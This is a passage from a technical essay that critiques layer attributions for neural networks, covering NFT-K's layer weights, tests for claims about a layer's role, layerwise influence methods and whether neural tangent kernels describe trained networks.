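In three of the four comparisons, the two networks are within 0.4 percentage points of each other. Differences this small could easily come from the random initialization or the choice of test examples. Alemohammad and colleagues highlight that the ten-layer NFT-K beat all the other networks on the digit task, but its lead over the 20-layer ordinary network is 0.03 percentage points, or three of the 10,000 test images.

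The 20-layer digit network is the exception. Its accuracy is 95.23%, against 97.22% for the ordinary network, or 477 errors instead of 278. The test set can't explain a gap this large, although another training run might narrow it. NFT-K is capable of matching the ordinary network, because it becomes one if every layer weight except those of the last layer is zero. Training evidently failed to find a solution that good. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that NFT-K makes a network easier to interpret without reducing its performance, but the 20-layer digit result in their table contradicts this.

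The paper reports no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much these accuracies would vary. It also describes no kernel computation. One infinite-width Gram matrix for all 60,000 MNIST training images would have 3.6 billion entries and fill about 14 gigabytes at four bytes each, and NFT-K needs one for each depth. A few thousand images would have been enough for a first comparison between a trained NFT-K network and the kernel predictor in the theorem. Without that comparison, the experiments show that the architecture can classify well, but they don't test whether the kernels describe the trained network.

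### What a layer weight measures

To interpret the trained models, Alemohammad and colleagues arranged the layer weights in a table with a row for each class and a column for each layer, and normalized every row. They displayed this table as a heatmap, along with two others that compare classes by the layers they use and layers by the classes they serve. From the ten-layer digit network they drew three main readings:

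- Only layer 1 contributes to the digit 2.
- The rows for 4 and 9 are similar, and layer 7 is critical for telling these digits apart because it appears only for the 4.
- Layers 1 and 7 are crucial for the network as a whole, and layer 1 plays a role for six of the ten digits.

The interpretation of the digit 2 is correct for its logit. Because only one layer weight is nonzero, the logit is the output of a network with one hidden layer, and no change to layers 2 to 10 can affect it. But the network labels an image as a 2 only if this logit is larger than the other nine, which can depend on later layers. A change to layer 5 could lower the logit for the digit 3 and so change an image's label from 3 to 2.

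Layer 1 also matters to all ten digits, not just six, because the input to every other layer passes through it. A zero layer weight disconnects one head from one logit but leaves the layer in place. In the review experiment, two layers had zero weights for both classes, and Alemohammad and colleagues describe this as reaching almost the same performance without a significant part of the network. That would be true if these were the last two layers, but if they were layers 2 and 3 of a five-layer network, removing them would cut off the input to layers 4 and 5.

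The most doubtful interpretation is that layer 7 helps separate 4 from 9. A layer weight scales a head's output, but what the head responds to depends on its output weights, and each class has its own set. Suppose layer 1 has a layer weight of 1 for both digits, and its head scores an image at $+3$ for the 4 and $-3$ for the 9. Layer 7 has a layer weight of 0.5 for the 4 and zero for the 9, and its head scores the image at 0.2 for the 4. The 4 then wins by 6.1. Layer 7 contributes only 0.1 of that margin, but it would still be the only visible difference between the two digits' rows in the heatmap.

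Layer weights, like the layer shares in the previous section, depend on scale. Multiplying a layer weight by 10 and dividing the corresponding output weights by 10 changes the heatmap but none of the logits. Normalizing the rows doesn't prevent this, because one can rescale a single layer. During training, if the steps are small and the projection has no effect, the square of a layer weight changes in fixed proportion to the squared length of its output weights. The proportion is the ratio of the two learning rates, which was 2.5 in the digit experiments. Different learning rates could therefore lead to different layer weights even in networks that compute much the same function.

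The theory offers little support for singling out one deep layer. The table below gives infinite-width kernel values for bias-free ReLU networks, calculated from the recursion in the first section and divided by $\ell+1$ so that every input has similarity 1 to itself.

| Depth $\ell$ | Inputs 60° apart | Inputs 90° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.471 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.229 |
| 6 | 0.401 | 0.306 |
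| 7 | 0.393 | 0.311 |
| 8 | 0.386 | 0.314 |
| 10 | 0.373 | 0.316 |

The depth-7 kernel is nearly the same as the depth-6 and depth-8 kernels, so moving weight from depth 7 to either of them would change little about the combined kernel except its overall size. If the digit networks behaved as the theorem assumes, it would be hard to tell from the data whether a model relies on layer 7 or layer 8. Real networks may learn features that make layer 7 special, but then the infinite-width kernels no longer describe them.

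Reporting the product $\omega_{\ell c}f^{(\ell)}_c(x)$ instead of the layer weight solves some of these problems. This product is the amount that layer $\ell$'s head adds to the logit for a particular image. The products add up to the logit exactly, and they don't change when a factor is shifted between the layer weight and the head. To explain why the network chose 4 over 9, one would subtract the product for 9 from the product for 4 at each layer. Each product still depends on all the layers below its head, so layer 7's product also reflects what layers 1 to 6 computed.

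### Could the zeros be chance?

Alemohammad and colleagues treat the zeros as informative, since a class with few nonzero layer weights seems to need only a few layers. But the share of zeros is close to one half in all four networks, even though they differ in task, depth and number of classes. The zeros may mostly reflect chance signs at initialization.

Alemohammad and colleagues initialized their networks with the Xavier normal method, which draws weights from a normal distribution with mean zero, but they don't separately specify how they initialized the layer weights. If they drew the layer weights the same way, about half started negative, and the first projection set those to zero. A head with a layer weight of zero gets no training signal for that class, because the gradient of its output weights is multiplied by the layer weight. The layer weight can then rise above zero only if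 the head's untrained output happens to be useful.

The random sign of a head's initial output could also matter if all the layer weights started out positive. For a given class, the output may happen to point away from the targets, even though the same output with the opposite sign would have been useful from the start. Training then lowers the layer weight, which may reach zero in a few steps, before the head has had time to improve.

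The reported numbers fit the coin-flip hypothesis well. In total, 158 of the 330 layer weights are zero, or 48%, and each network's count lies within 1.3 standard deviations of one half. Independent coin flips would also reproduce several of the patterns that seem meaningful:

- In a table of ten digits and ten layers, at least one digit would have exactly one nonzero layer weight in about 9% of networks.
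- A given layer would have nonzero weights for six or more of the ten digits 38% of the time.
- With only two classes, a quarter of all layers would have no nonzero weights, which is 2.5 layers out of ten on average.

The similarity between 4 and 9 is harder to dismiss as chance, because these digits look alike and a pair picked at random from the 45 possible pairs would rarely be this one. But several other pairs also look alike, and Alemohammad and colleagues did not say before training which pair they expected to be similar.

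The zeros may still not be due to chance, since a real preference for certain layers could also leave about half of the weights at zero. One could test this with fairly little compute by starting every layer weight at the same positive value, training the network from perhaps 20 random starts, and checking whether the same layer weights go to zero each time. If the digit 2 relied on layer 1 alone in most runs, the interpretation would deserve much more confidence. Alemohammad and colleagues released their code, which should show how they set the initial layer weights.

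### Explaining a redesigned network

The best argument for NFT-K is that the explanation is part of the model. The surrogates in the earlier section imitate a network, so a user must first check how closely they match it. NFT-K's logits are sums over layers by construction, so the products of layer weights and head outputs describe its calculation exactly. This is true without the theorem, at any width and however much the features change in training. NFT-K needs little additional computation, and in three of the four comparisons it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. It may be a reasonable choice for someone who is free to choose a model from the start.

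NFT-K is much less useful for understanding an existing network, because it trains a new network with different connections and its layer weights describe only that new network. Connecting a head to layer 2 trains that layer to produce features that a linear classifier can use immediately, whereas in an ordinary network the same layer only has to produce features that are useful to layer 3. The two networks may therefore compute different features at the same layer even if they agree on most images.

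NeuroView provides direct evidence that such a redesign changes a network's behavior. Barberan and colleagues trained an ordinary VGG11, an image network with 11 layers, and a NeuroView version of it on photographs of ten kinds of scenes. The ordinary network classified 92.9% of the images correctly and the NeuroView version 94.0%; for barns, the figures were 95% and 94%. When the researchers removed the red channel from the images, the ordinary network recognized none of the barns, while the NeuroView version recognized 63%. Without the green channel, the ordinary network recognized 71% and the NeuroView version 17%. An explanation of how the NeuroView network uses color would therefore have been badly wrong about the ordinary one. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on NFT-K.

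The design has had little follow-up. *NeuroView-RNN* (Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Each time step has its own output weights, and the user reads the step's importance directly from them, with no separate layer weight to trade off against them. These networks did better than ordinary recurrent networks on most of the time-series datasets tested. On movie reviews, which vary in length, they scored about two percentage points lower, with 90.12% against 91.87% in the best case. No independent replication of NFT-K appears to have been published, and its readings of the digits still come from one training run at each depth.

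## Checking a layer attribution

Suppose someone reports that layer 7 determines whether a ten-layer digit network classifies an image as a 4. This claim is too vague to test. It may mean that the network classifies images as 4s because of what layer 7 learned during training. It may mean that no network of this design could recognize 4s as well without layer 7. Or it may only mean that one can tell 4s from other digits using layer 7's activations. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

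Writing down the expected result before testing also helps. For example, the prediction might be that undoing layer 7's training will make the network misclassify more 4s than undoing any other layer's. Ten layers and ten digits make 100 combinations, so about five will look unusual at the usual 5% level even if there is no real effect.

### Repeating the training run

The cheapest test for a small network is to train it again from perhaps 20 random starts, compute the attribution the same way each time, and rank the layers by their contribution to the 4s. Kendall's $\tau$, used earlier to compare surrogates with networks, can also compare two rankings of layers. For unrelated rankings of ten layers, $\tau$ averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, so agreement between just two runs means little unless $\tau$ is above about 0.5. Twenty runs give 190 pairs, and the average $\tau$ of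 unrelated rankings would then rarely stray more than 0.04 from zero. An average of 0.1 would therefore be a real effect but nearly useless, because two runs would agree on the order of only 55% of the pairs of layers. (NFT-K's many zeros produce ties, which call for a version of $\tau$ that corrects for them.)

One can check a claim about layer 7 alone by counting the runs in which it ranks first. By chance, it would rank first in about two of the 20 runs, and the probability of it ranking first in six or more is only about 1%.

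If the rankings disagree, the task and design do not favor layer 7, and any general claim about it fails. The original network might still depend on layer 7, since another network can learn the same task differently. Agreement is not conclusive either. Unscaled depth-$\ell$ kernels get larger with depth, so an attribution based on them may rank deep layers first in every run, whatever the network has learned.

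### Controls with an untrained network and shuffled labels

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one reveals that kind of built-in bias. For an attribution based on the eNTK, one computes the layerwise kernels at initialization, fits the kernel predictor to the same labels and compares the layers' shares with those after training. If layer 7's share is much the same, training did not make that layer important. The earlier worked example, in which the first layer's weights supplied 59% of the output, would necessarily fail this control because it used the infinite-width kernel, which is the same before and after training. The 59% therefore came entirely from the design, the inputs and the labels.

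Failing this control undermines the claim that layer 7 learned something special about 4s, but it doesn't make the attribution wrong. In the lazy regime, the kernels hardly change during training, so the layer shares before and after should match.

One can test whether the attribution depends on what 4s look like by shuffling the labels among the training images and repeating the whole procedure, including training. Large networks can fit random labels, so the new network will still produce confident logits on its training images, and the comparison should use those images. The images labeled "4" will now show an arbitrary mix of digits, so if layer 7 still stands out for them as much as before, the pattern has nothing to do with the shape of a 4.

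The test uses the difference between layer 7's share for the 4s and its average share for the other digits. With 19 runs on shuffled labels, the real network would show the largest difference by luck only one time in 20. The comparison should be between classes rather than between the layers' overall shares, because memorizing random labels is harder than recognizing digits and a network may use more of its layers to do it.

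### Removing a head or a kernel

The next tests intervene on the model. Alemohammad and colleagues gave every hidden layer of NFT-K its own output head, so one easy intervention is to set layer 7's layer weight for the digit 4 to zero and classify the test images again. The logit for the 4 changes by exactly the amount that the head contributed. The number of labels that change is more informative, because even a large contribution may not affect the label if the logit for the 4 is far above the others.

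One can also remove the head and then refit the rest of the model to test whether the head was necessary. The results with and without refitting can be very different. In the worked example, deleting the first layer's kernel while keeping the training examples' weights lowers the output from 0.393 to 0.162, but refitting those weights raises it to 0.399.

If accuracy on the 4s recovers after refitting, layer 7's head was replaceable, but the original model may still have used it. The claim that layer 7 is necessary should rest on a loss of accuracy that remains after refitting, is larger than for any other head, and persists across random starts.

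Infinite-width theory predicts that no single deep head will pass this test, because the kernels at neighboring depths are nearly the same. Removing several adjacent heads together would be a fairer test of whether the model depends on that part of the network.

The result of removing layer 7's head also depends on how much of the network is refit. Retraining the whole network lets the hidden layers reorganize, while refitting only the heads and layer weights keeps the learned features fixed. In both cases layer 7 still feeds the later layers, so removing its head does not test what would happen without the layer's own computation.

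### Resetting a layer's parameters

One can undo what a layer learned by saving the network's initial parameters before training, then copying that layer's initial values back into the trained network. The other layers keep their trained values, and the network is not retrained.

This is a particularly good test of layerwise kernels because, in the lazy regime, they predict the result exactly. Take a single-output network that starts with an output of zero and trains on squared loss. Its parameters end up at

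$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_i\alpha_i\nabla_\theta f(x_i),$$

and its output is $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$. Resetting layer $\ell$ deletes that layer's part of $\theta-\theta_0$, so the output falls by

$$\nabla_{\theta_\ell}f(x)\cdot\sum_i\alpha_i\nabla_{\theta_\ell}f(x_i)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,G_\ell(x,x_i).$$

The right side is the layer's contribution in the attribution table. Resetting the first layer in the worked example should therefore lower the output by 0.231. One can compare the measured and predicted drops for every layer on a few hundred test images. If they differ greatly, the kernel attribution does not describe what the layers contribute in this network.

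Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) ran the reset experiment on ordinary image networks in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, though they measured test error rather than individual logits. They call a layer critical if resetting it ruins the network and ambient if resetting it makes almost no difference. They also replaced a layer's parameters with fresh random values from the same distribution.

The simplest network tested had three hidden layers of 256 units and classified MNIST digits. Replacing any one layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting the first layer to its starting values also damaged accuracy, but resetting any other layer had little effect. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not obviously predict whether resetting it would do damage, so measuring that distance is a poor substitute for resetting the layer. Across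 five random starts per design, the later layers became more robust to resetting as the networks got wider. The trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, which is harder to classify.

In VGG networks, too, the early layers were critical and the late ones mostly ambient. Residual networks (ResNets) had critical layers spread throughout. These networks consist of blocks grouped into stages, and each block adds a correction to its input. The input can bypass the correction unchanged, except in the first block of each stage, which changes the data's shape. Zhang and colleagues reset the blocks after the first in each stage, one at a time. They also trained networks with all of those blocks frozen at their starting values, and networks without them.

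| Data | Network | Error of the full network (%) | Points added by resetting one block (mean) | Points added by freezing the blocks | Points added by removing the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet101 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet152 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 34.7 | 3.8 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 32.8 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
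| ImageNet | ResNet152 | 31.7 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 |

Resetting one block of ResNet152 on CIFAR-10 adds only 0.2 percentage points of error on average, but the network performed badly when Zhang and colleagues reset all the blocks at once. Resetting about half of them, chosen carefully, did much less harm. In the fully connected digit networks, the layers above the first were likewise ambient when reset one at a time but not when reset together. Resetting a single layer can therefore fail to detect its contribution if other layers can compensate for it.

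The last two columns measure what the task requires, because those networks were trained with the blocks already missing or frozen. On CIFAR-10, the error of a network without the blocks is within a point of the full network's. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder set of photographs, removing the blocks from ResNet152 adds almost ten points of error, but freezing them adds only four. Even untrained blocks are useful on ImageNet, so "ambient" can only mean that a layer's *training* was dispensable.

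These networks used neither batch normalization (a rescaling of activations during training) nor weight decay, which made them several points less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues added both, the contrast between critical and ambient layers was still clear.

Testing the claim about 4s requires measuring the error on each digit separately. Resetting a critical first layer ruins the classification of all ten digits, which is little evidence that the layer decides the 4s in particular. The claim would be supported if resetting layer 7 caused far more errors on 4s than on other digits, and far more errors on 4s than resetting any other layer did. If the network still classifies 4s correctly after the reset, what layer 7 learned was not necessary for them in this network, at least while the other layers remained intact.

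### Which layers' gradients identify influential examples?

A layer attribution may also be a claim about training data, for instance that certain images influenced a decision through layer 7. Data attribution researchers have disagreed about which layer's gradients to use, mostly because using all of them takes too much computation. Many of their experiments use TracIn, which takes the dot product of the loss gradients at a training example and a test example and sums it over several checkpoints. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of the logits times the error signal, so TracIn restricted to one layer is essentially that layer's kernel weighted by the two errors.

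The last layer was the usual choice for computing influence scores, but Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued against it in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*. They observed that nearly all training examples use the weights of late layers, so the examples push these weights in conflicting directions. If one example pushes a weight up by 5 and another pushes it down by 4.9, the weight moves by only 0.1, yet both examples receive large influence scores. Yeh and colleagues measure this cancellation by adding up the sizes of all the pushes during training and dividing by the distance the weights moved, which gives 99 in this example.

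They tested the argument by deletion. For each test text, they removed the training examples with the highest scores, retrained, and measured the change in the prediction for the right class, which should fall. Removing the examples with the most negative scores should raise it. A small convolutional network for sorting news stories gave these results, averaged over different numbers of removed examples:

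| Layer used | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The two early layers did better than the two late ones, and the first layer alone did about as well as all of them together. The difference was larger with BERT. On comments labeled toxic or not, removing helpful examples changed the prediction by −0.100 when Yeh and colleagues chose them by the word embeddings and by −0.013 when they chose them by the last layer. This evidence is unusually direct because the numbers come from retrained models, averaged over ten for each of 40 comments and each number of removals. But the BERT experiments compared only the word embeddings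 and the last layer, and Yeh and colleagues did not test models that generate text.

The gradients of word embeddings contain information about context because they pass back through every later layer, even though the table of word vectors contains none. Yeh and colleagues found a gradient similarity of 0.34 for the word "not" between two sentences that used it as a plain negation, and −0.05 when one of the sentences instead contained "not only". The first layer's gradients are therefore useful partly because of what the later layers compute, so the success of word embeddings is no reason to think that decisions take place in the first layer.

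Vitel and Chhabra (2025) answered in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They mislabeled part of the training data for eight language tasks, fine-tuned four language models, removed the 30% of examples that each method rated least helpful, and retrained. They judged each setting by test accuracy across ten random seeds. Word embeddings did have the lowest cancellation, but the correlation between cancellation and accuracy ranged only from −0.4 to 0.3 across models and methods. For Mistral 7B, layers 8 to 15 of its 32 worked best, and the classification head generally did worst. RoBERTa-Large, a smaller model, did best with its last group of attention layers.

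They also explain why cancellation may be harmless, using a mislabeled and a correctly labeled example that push a weight in opposite directions. The pushes cancel, but they are what distinguishes the two examples. The same point applies to a deletion test, because removing one of two opposing examples leaves the other's push unopposed, and the weight may end up with a quite different value.

In Vitel and Chhabra's experiments on Llama-3.2 1B, removing training examples based on any layer's scores did no better than removing them at random. On Mistral, the classification head rose from 12th place to first when they let each validation example vote on which training examples to remove, instead of averaging the scores. A layer's rank can thus depend on how one combines its scores.

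Yeh and colleagues looked for the examples behind one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra looked for examples that harm a model in general. Someone explaining a single decision should therefore give more weight to Yeh and colleagues' deletion test, but Vitel and Chhabra's work is still a good reason not to use cancellation as a shortcut for choosing a layer.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examines influence by layer in a much larger model, with 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how the trained parameters, and so the output, would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Like TracIn, it multiplies gradients, but it puts the inverse of a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss between them. Grosse and colleagues approximate this matrix by treating the layers as independent,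 so the influence splits into one term per layer. Apart from a small constant added for stability, the inverse also cancels the effect of rescaling a layer's weights, so these terms avoid much of the scale problem of plain layerwise kernels.

Influence was spread almost evenly from the lowest layers to the highest when averaged over 50 queries and the 500 most influential passages for each. But influence came from the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and mostly from the middle layers for arithmetic, programming and translation. For a sentence about how economists measure inflation, the passages ranked highest using only the lower or only the upper layers repeated the phrase "consumer price index". The passage ranked highest using only the middle layers discussed other economic indicators without using the phrase. Grosse and colleagues conclude that using only the final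 layer is likely to miss important patterns. However, they judged the layers by reading the passages and did not retrain the model without those passages.

*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) renews the case for using the last layer. It argues that the earlier comparisons do not settle the question for pretrained models that generate text. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient of the output matrix was up to 27.8 times that of the average layer. The paper's method, RISE, uses only this matrix, whose gradient requires no backward pass through the network. On a 6.9-billion-parameter model, RISE averaged 0.912 over three retrieval tasks, where 1 is perfect, against 0.737 for the best competitor.

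Most of that lead came from finding texts with a planted trigger word, and another method did slightly better on each of the other two tasks. In these tests, Ran and colleagues compare RISE with other methods, not with the same method applied to other layers, so the advantage may not come from the choice of layer. Large gradients are also weak evidence, because they depend on scale and, by the cancellation argument, could be a warning sign.

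Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic doubt about all of this work. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* found that these methods performed poorly in most settings, partly because a model's parameters can change without its behavior changing. Vitel and Chhabra reply that those experiments averaged over all layers, but their own failure on Llama suggests that choosing better layers is not always enough. The practical test of a claim about layer 7 is to remove the examples that layer 7's gradients rank highest, retrain, and compare the resulting change with the changes from removing other layers' top-ranked examples and from removing random examples.

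### What probes and activation kernels measure

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on one layer's activations while the network stays fixed. If a probe on layer 7 separates 4s from 9s, the activations there contain easily readable information about the difference, but the network may not use it. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, the brightness of an image and the slant of its strokes, and the output weights are 0 for brightness and 1 for slant. A probe can recover brightness perfectly even though brightness has no effect on the network's decision.

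A kernel built from activations has the same limitation, because it compares what a layer represents without accounting for how later layers use it. The layerwise kernel of the weights that produce the two numbers also includes the backward factor, which is zero for the brightness unit. Ran and colleagues support their choice of the output layer partly with the finding that similarities between tokens' activations vary little in the middle layers and more again near the end. This indicates where activations are easy to tell apart, but it doesn't identify which layers' training shaped the output.

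Zhang and colleagues could reset the third hidden layer of their digit network to its random starting values with little loss of accuracy, and the final linear classifier still identified the digits from that layer's activations. A probe on that layer would therefore succeed whether or not the layer had learned anything. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because later layers may use information that a linear classifier cannot extract. Testing whether the network uses what a probe has found requires changing that part of the activations and checking whether the logits change.

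The table matches each test to the claim about layer 7 that it can settle.

| Test | Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from many random starts | This design and task favor layer 7 | Layer rankings agree no better than chance |
| Untrained network | Training made layer 7 important | Its share is the same before training |
| Shuffled labels | Its role depends on what 4s look like | It stands out as much for arbitrary classes |
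| Remove its head, no refitting | This model's 4s depend on the head | Almost no labels change |
| Remove its head or kernel and refit | The model cannot do without it | Accuracy on 4s recovers |
| Reset its parameters | What it learned is needed for 4s in this network | The 4s survive, or all digits suffer equally |
| Remove its top-ranked examples and retrain | Its gradients identify influential data | Random removal has as much effect |
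| Linear probe or activation kernel | One can read the class from layer 7 | A probe does no better than guessing (linear readout only) |

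## Judging whether a fixed kernel describes the trained network

A layer attribution based on a kernel can only be as good as the kernel's description of the network. People often say that a network behaves like its NTK, but this can mean three different things:

- The infinite-width NTK, computed from the design alone, predicts the trained network's outputs.
- The eNTK at initialization predicts them.
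- The eNTK after training predicts them.

In each case, the prediction comes from a kernel predictor fitted to training examples. The three kernels are identical in the infinite-width limit, so the claims are either all true or all false there. In a finite network, the kernels can differ widely, and evidence for one claim may have little bearing on the others.

### What the trained kernel already contains

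Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) give an example of such a difference in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*. They trained a network to predict the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting from only the chemical elements it contains. Then they ran kernel ridge regression with the network's eNTK from before and after training.

| Predictor | Mean error | Root mean square error |
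|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |
| eNTK after training | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
| eNTK at initialization | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |

The trained kernel nearly matches the network, while the initial kernel's mean error is about ten times as large. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Predicting zero for every compound would give a mean error equal to the average temperature, about 17.5 K. A large enough ridge pulls every prediction towards zero, so a better choice of ridge should have brought the initial kernel's error down to at least that level, which is still far above 2.24 K.

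The trained kernel's success doesn't show that a fixed kernel governed training, because the kernel is computed from gradients at parameters that training had already adapted to the task. In the extreme case, a kernel could equal 1 for two inputs of the same class and −1 for two inputs of different classes. A kernel predictor using it would need only one labeled example to classify every input, but computing the kernel would already require recognizing the classes.

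Chen, He and Su (2020), in *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain why a kernel that ignores the labels is at a disadvantage. Suppose each photograph in a dataset shows an animal (a cat or a dog) and a piece of furniture (a chair or a bench). A dog with a chair and a dog with a bench should be similar when sorting by animal but very different when sorting by furniture. The infinite-width NTK and the eNTK at initialization each give these two photographs the same similarity in both tasks. With enough labeled photographs, a kernel predictor could still learn either task through its weights, but training the network can do better by producing a different kernel for each task.

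Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how the trained kernel depends on the amount of training data. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish dogs from horses, using between 500 and about a million images, and then used the trained network's eNTK to fit a kernel predictor to only 500 images. The predictor's test error kept falling as the network's training set grew. An attribution from this predictor would divide each decision among those 500 images and give no credit to the many others that shaped the kernel.

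The same problem affects layers, because a layer's kernel also depends on the layers before it. If layer 2 learned to detect wheels, the kernels of later layers may contribute most of the "car" logit.

### Testing the two untrained kernels

Researchers first compared accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which a 21-layer convolutional network classified 75.57% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the corresponding infinite-width kernel classified 64.09% correctly. Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found that kernel methods did better than fully connected networks of finite width but worse than convolutional ones. A gap in either direction counts against the claim that the kernel predicts the network's classifications, because two models with different accuracies must disagree on some inputs.

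In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) asked when during training the kernel becomes useful. They trained ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for up to 200 epochs (passes through the training data). At various points they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the current parameters and trained only that approximation from then on. Doing this at the start amounts to using the eNTK at initialization. When they switched after three or four epochs, the linear model's final error was at most a third of what it was when they switched at the start. When they switched after 30 to 90 epochs, the linear model did as well as the fully trained network.

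Part of that match is automatic, because the linear approximation starts from the network's current output and switching to it late in training keeps most of the accuracy the network already has. Vyas and colleagues removed this advantage by leaving the network's output out of the kernel predictor. Their trained kernel still came very close to the network's accuracy when both used the same training images. This is better evidence that the trained kernel describes the network, though equally accurate models can still classify individual images differently.

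Vyas and colleagues also compared how quickly the test error falls as the number of training examples $n$ grows. They fitted a power law $n^{-\beta}$ to each model's errors on the dog and horse task, because the models' ranking at one dataset size can easily reverse at another. All the models used squared loss, the same optimizer settings and a parametrization under which they would coincide at infinite width.

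| Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| eNTK at initialization | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

The network's exponent stayed between 0.29 and 0.31 when Vyas and colleagues used the full training set for every step, removed momentum, or trained to convergence instead of stopping early. Kernels taken from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images and then frozen had much lower exponents, 0.103 and 0.097, so no single trained kernel describes what the network would do with more data. These results come from two-class problems with small images, and Vyas and colleagues claim only that such gaps exist in realistic settings, not that they are universal.

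The initial kernel may still be useful for cruder predictions. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) compared networks with their linear approximations in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* The approximations could rank certain tasks by how hard they were for the networks, even when the two had very different accuracies. The networks were not always more accurate. But a kernel that correctly predicts which task is harder may still give the wrong explanation for why a network classified a particular image as a 4.

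Neural tangent kernel theory suggests that wide networks should be faster to optimize, give reliable uncertainty estimates and forget less when they learn several tasks in a row. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023), Wenger and colleagues found that wide versions of practical architectures did not show this behavior.

### A test in which the kernel was the right answer

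Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested the theory under more favorable conditions in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*. They trained networks with hidden layers of 10,000 units on simulated regression problems, using squared loss and a small learning rate. They drew the targets at random from a distribution defined by the NTK of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, so regression with that kernel was the best possible method. Each of the 50 datasets had 1,000 points with 15 inputs, and they used two thirds of the points for training.

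| Hidden layers | Network's error | Error of the matching NTK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.063 |

If the networks had behaved like their kernels, the errors in each row would have been similar. The random function that a network computes before training explains only part of the difference. As the first section explained, some of this function remains in the final prediction. The simulated targets contain a random function of the same kind plus an independent part, so the leftover should on average be no larger than the kernel predictor's own error of 0.063. The two errors are independent, so together they would come to at most about 0.09. (This assumes that the networks started with the weight distribution on which the kernel is based.)

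Unfinished training could explain much of the rest. The theorem describes a fully trained network, but a network is very slow to fit the directions in which the kernel has small eigenvalues. Liu and colleagues stopped training after 3,000 epochs for networks with one hidden layer and 6,000 for networks with two. One could check this explanation by stopping the kernel predictor's training at the same point and comparing its outputs with the network's. Without such a check, the experiment shows that very wide networks trained in a fairly ordinary way can differ from the fully trained kernel predictor, but it doesn't show that their kernels changed.

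The result for depth is more directly relevant to layer attributions. Adding a second hidden layer lowered the network's error by about 7% but changed the NTK's error by about 0.01%. Kernels for randomly initialized, untrained networks did practically as well as the NTKs. At least on this task, predictive error is almost no use for identifying the right depth, or even the right type of kernel.

### Finite width

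The eNTK of a finite network moves during training at a rate that depends on the remaining errors. Chen and colleagues use an equation by Huang and Yau for this, here for squared loss averaged over $N$ training examples:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Theta_t(x,x')=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \Theta^{(3)}_t(x,x',x_i)\,\bigl(f_t(x_i)-y_i\bigr).$$

The third-order kernel $\Theta^{(3)}$ measures how much a training step on example $x_i$ changes the similarity of $x$ and $x'$. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/width, so the kernels of wider networks change less during training. Large errors and long training both make the kernel change more.

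A change in the kernel doesn't always affect the predictions. The two-parameter network $f(x)=v\max(wx,0)$ from the first section, with $w=2$ and $v=3$, outputs 12 at $x=2$. Training it by gradient flow until it outputs 11 there reduces $w^2+v^2$ from 13 to about 12.08, which lowers every kernel value for positive inputs by 7%. But the initial kernel still predicts exactly how much the output at $x=1$ drops, which is $26/52=0.5$, from 6 to 5.5. Without a ridge, multiplying all kernel values by the same number doesn't change the predictions, so only changes in their relative sizes matter.

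How wide a network must be for a fixed kernel to describe it depends on the task. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks on small samples of standard image datasets and measured the relative growth of the Gram matrix's trace (the sum of its diagonal). This growth fell with width $m$ approximately as $m^{-0.8}$ in their shallower networks and $m^{-0.7}$ in the deeper ones. At these rates, reducing the growth tenfold requires a shallower network to be about 18 times as wide and a deeper one about 27 times. They place the transition from feature learning to kernel-like behavior at a width of about 500 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

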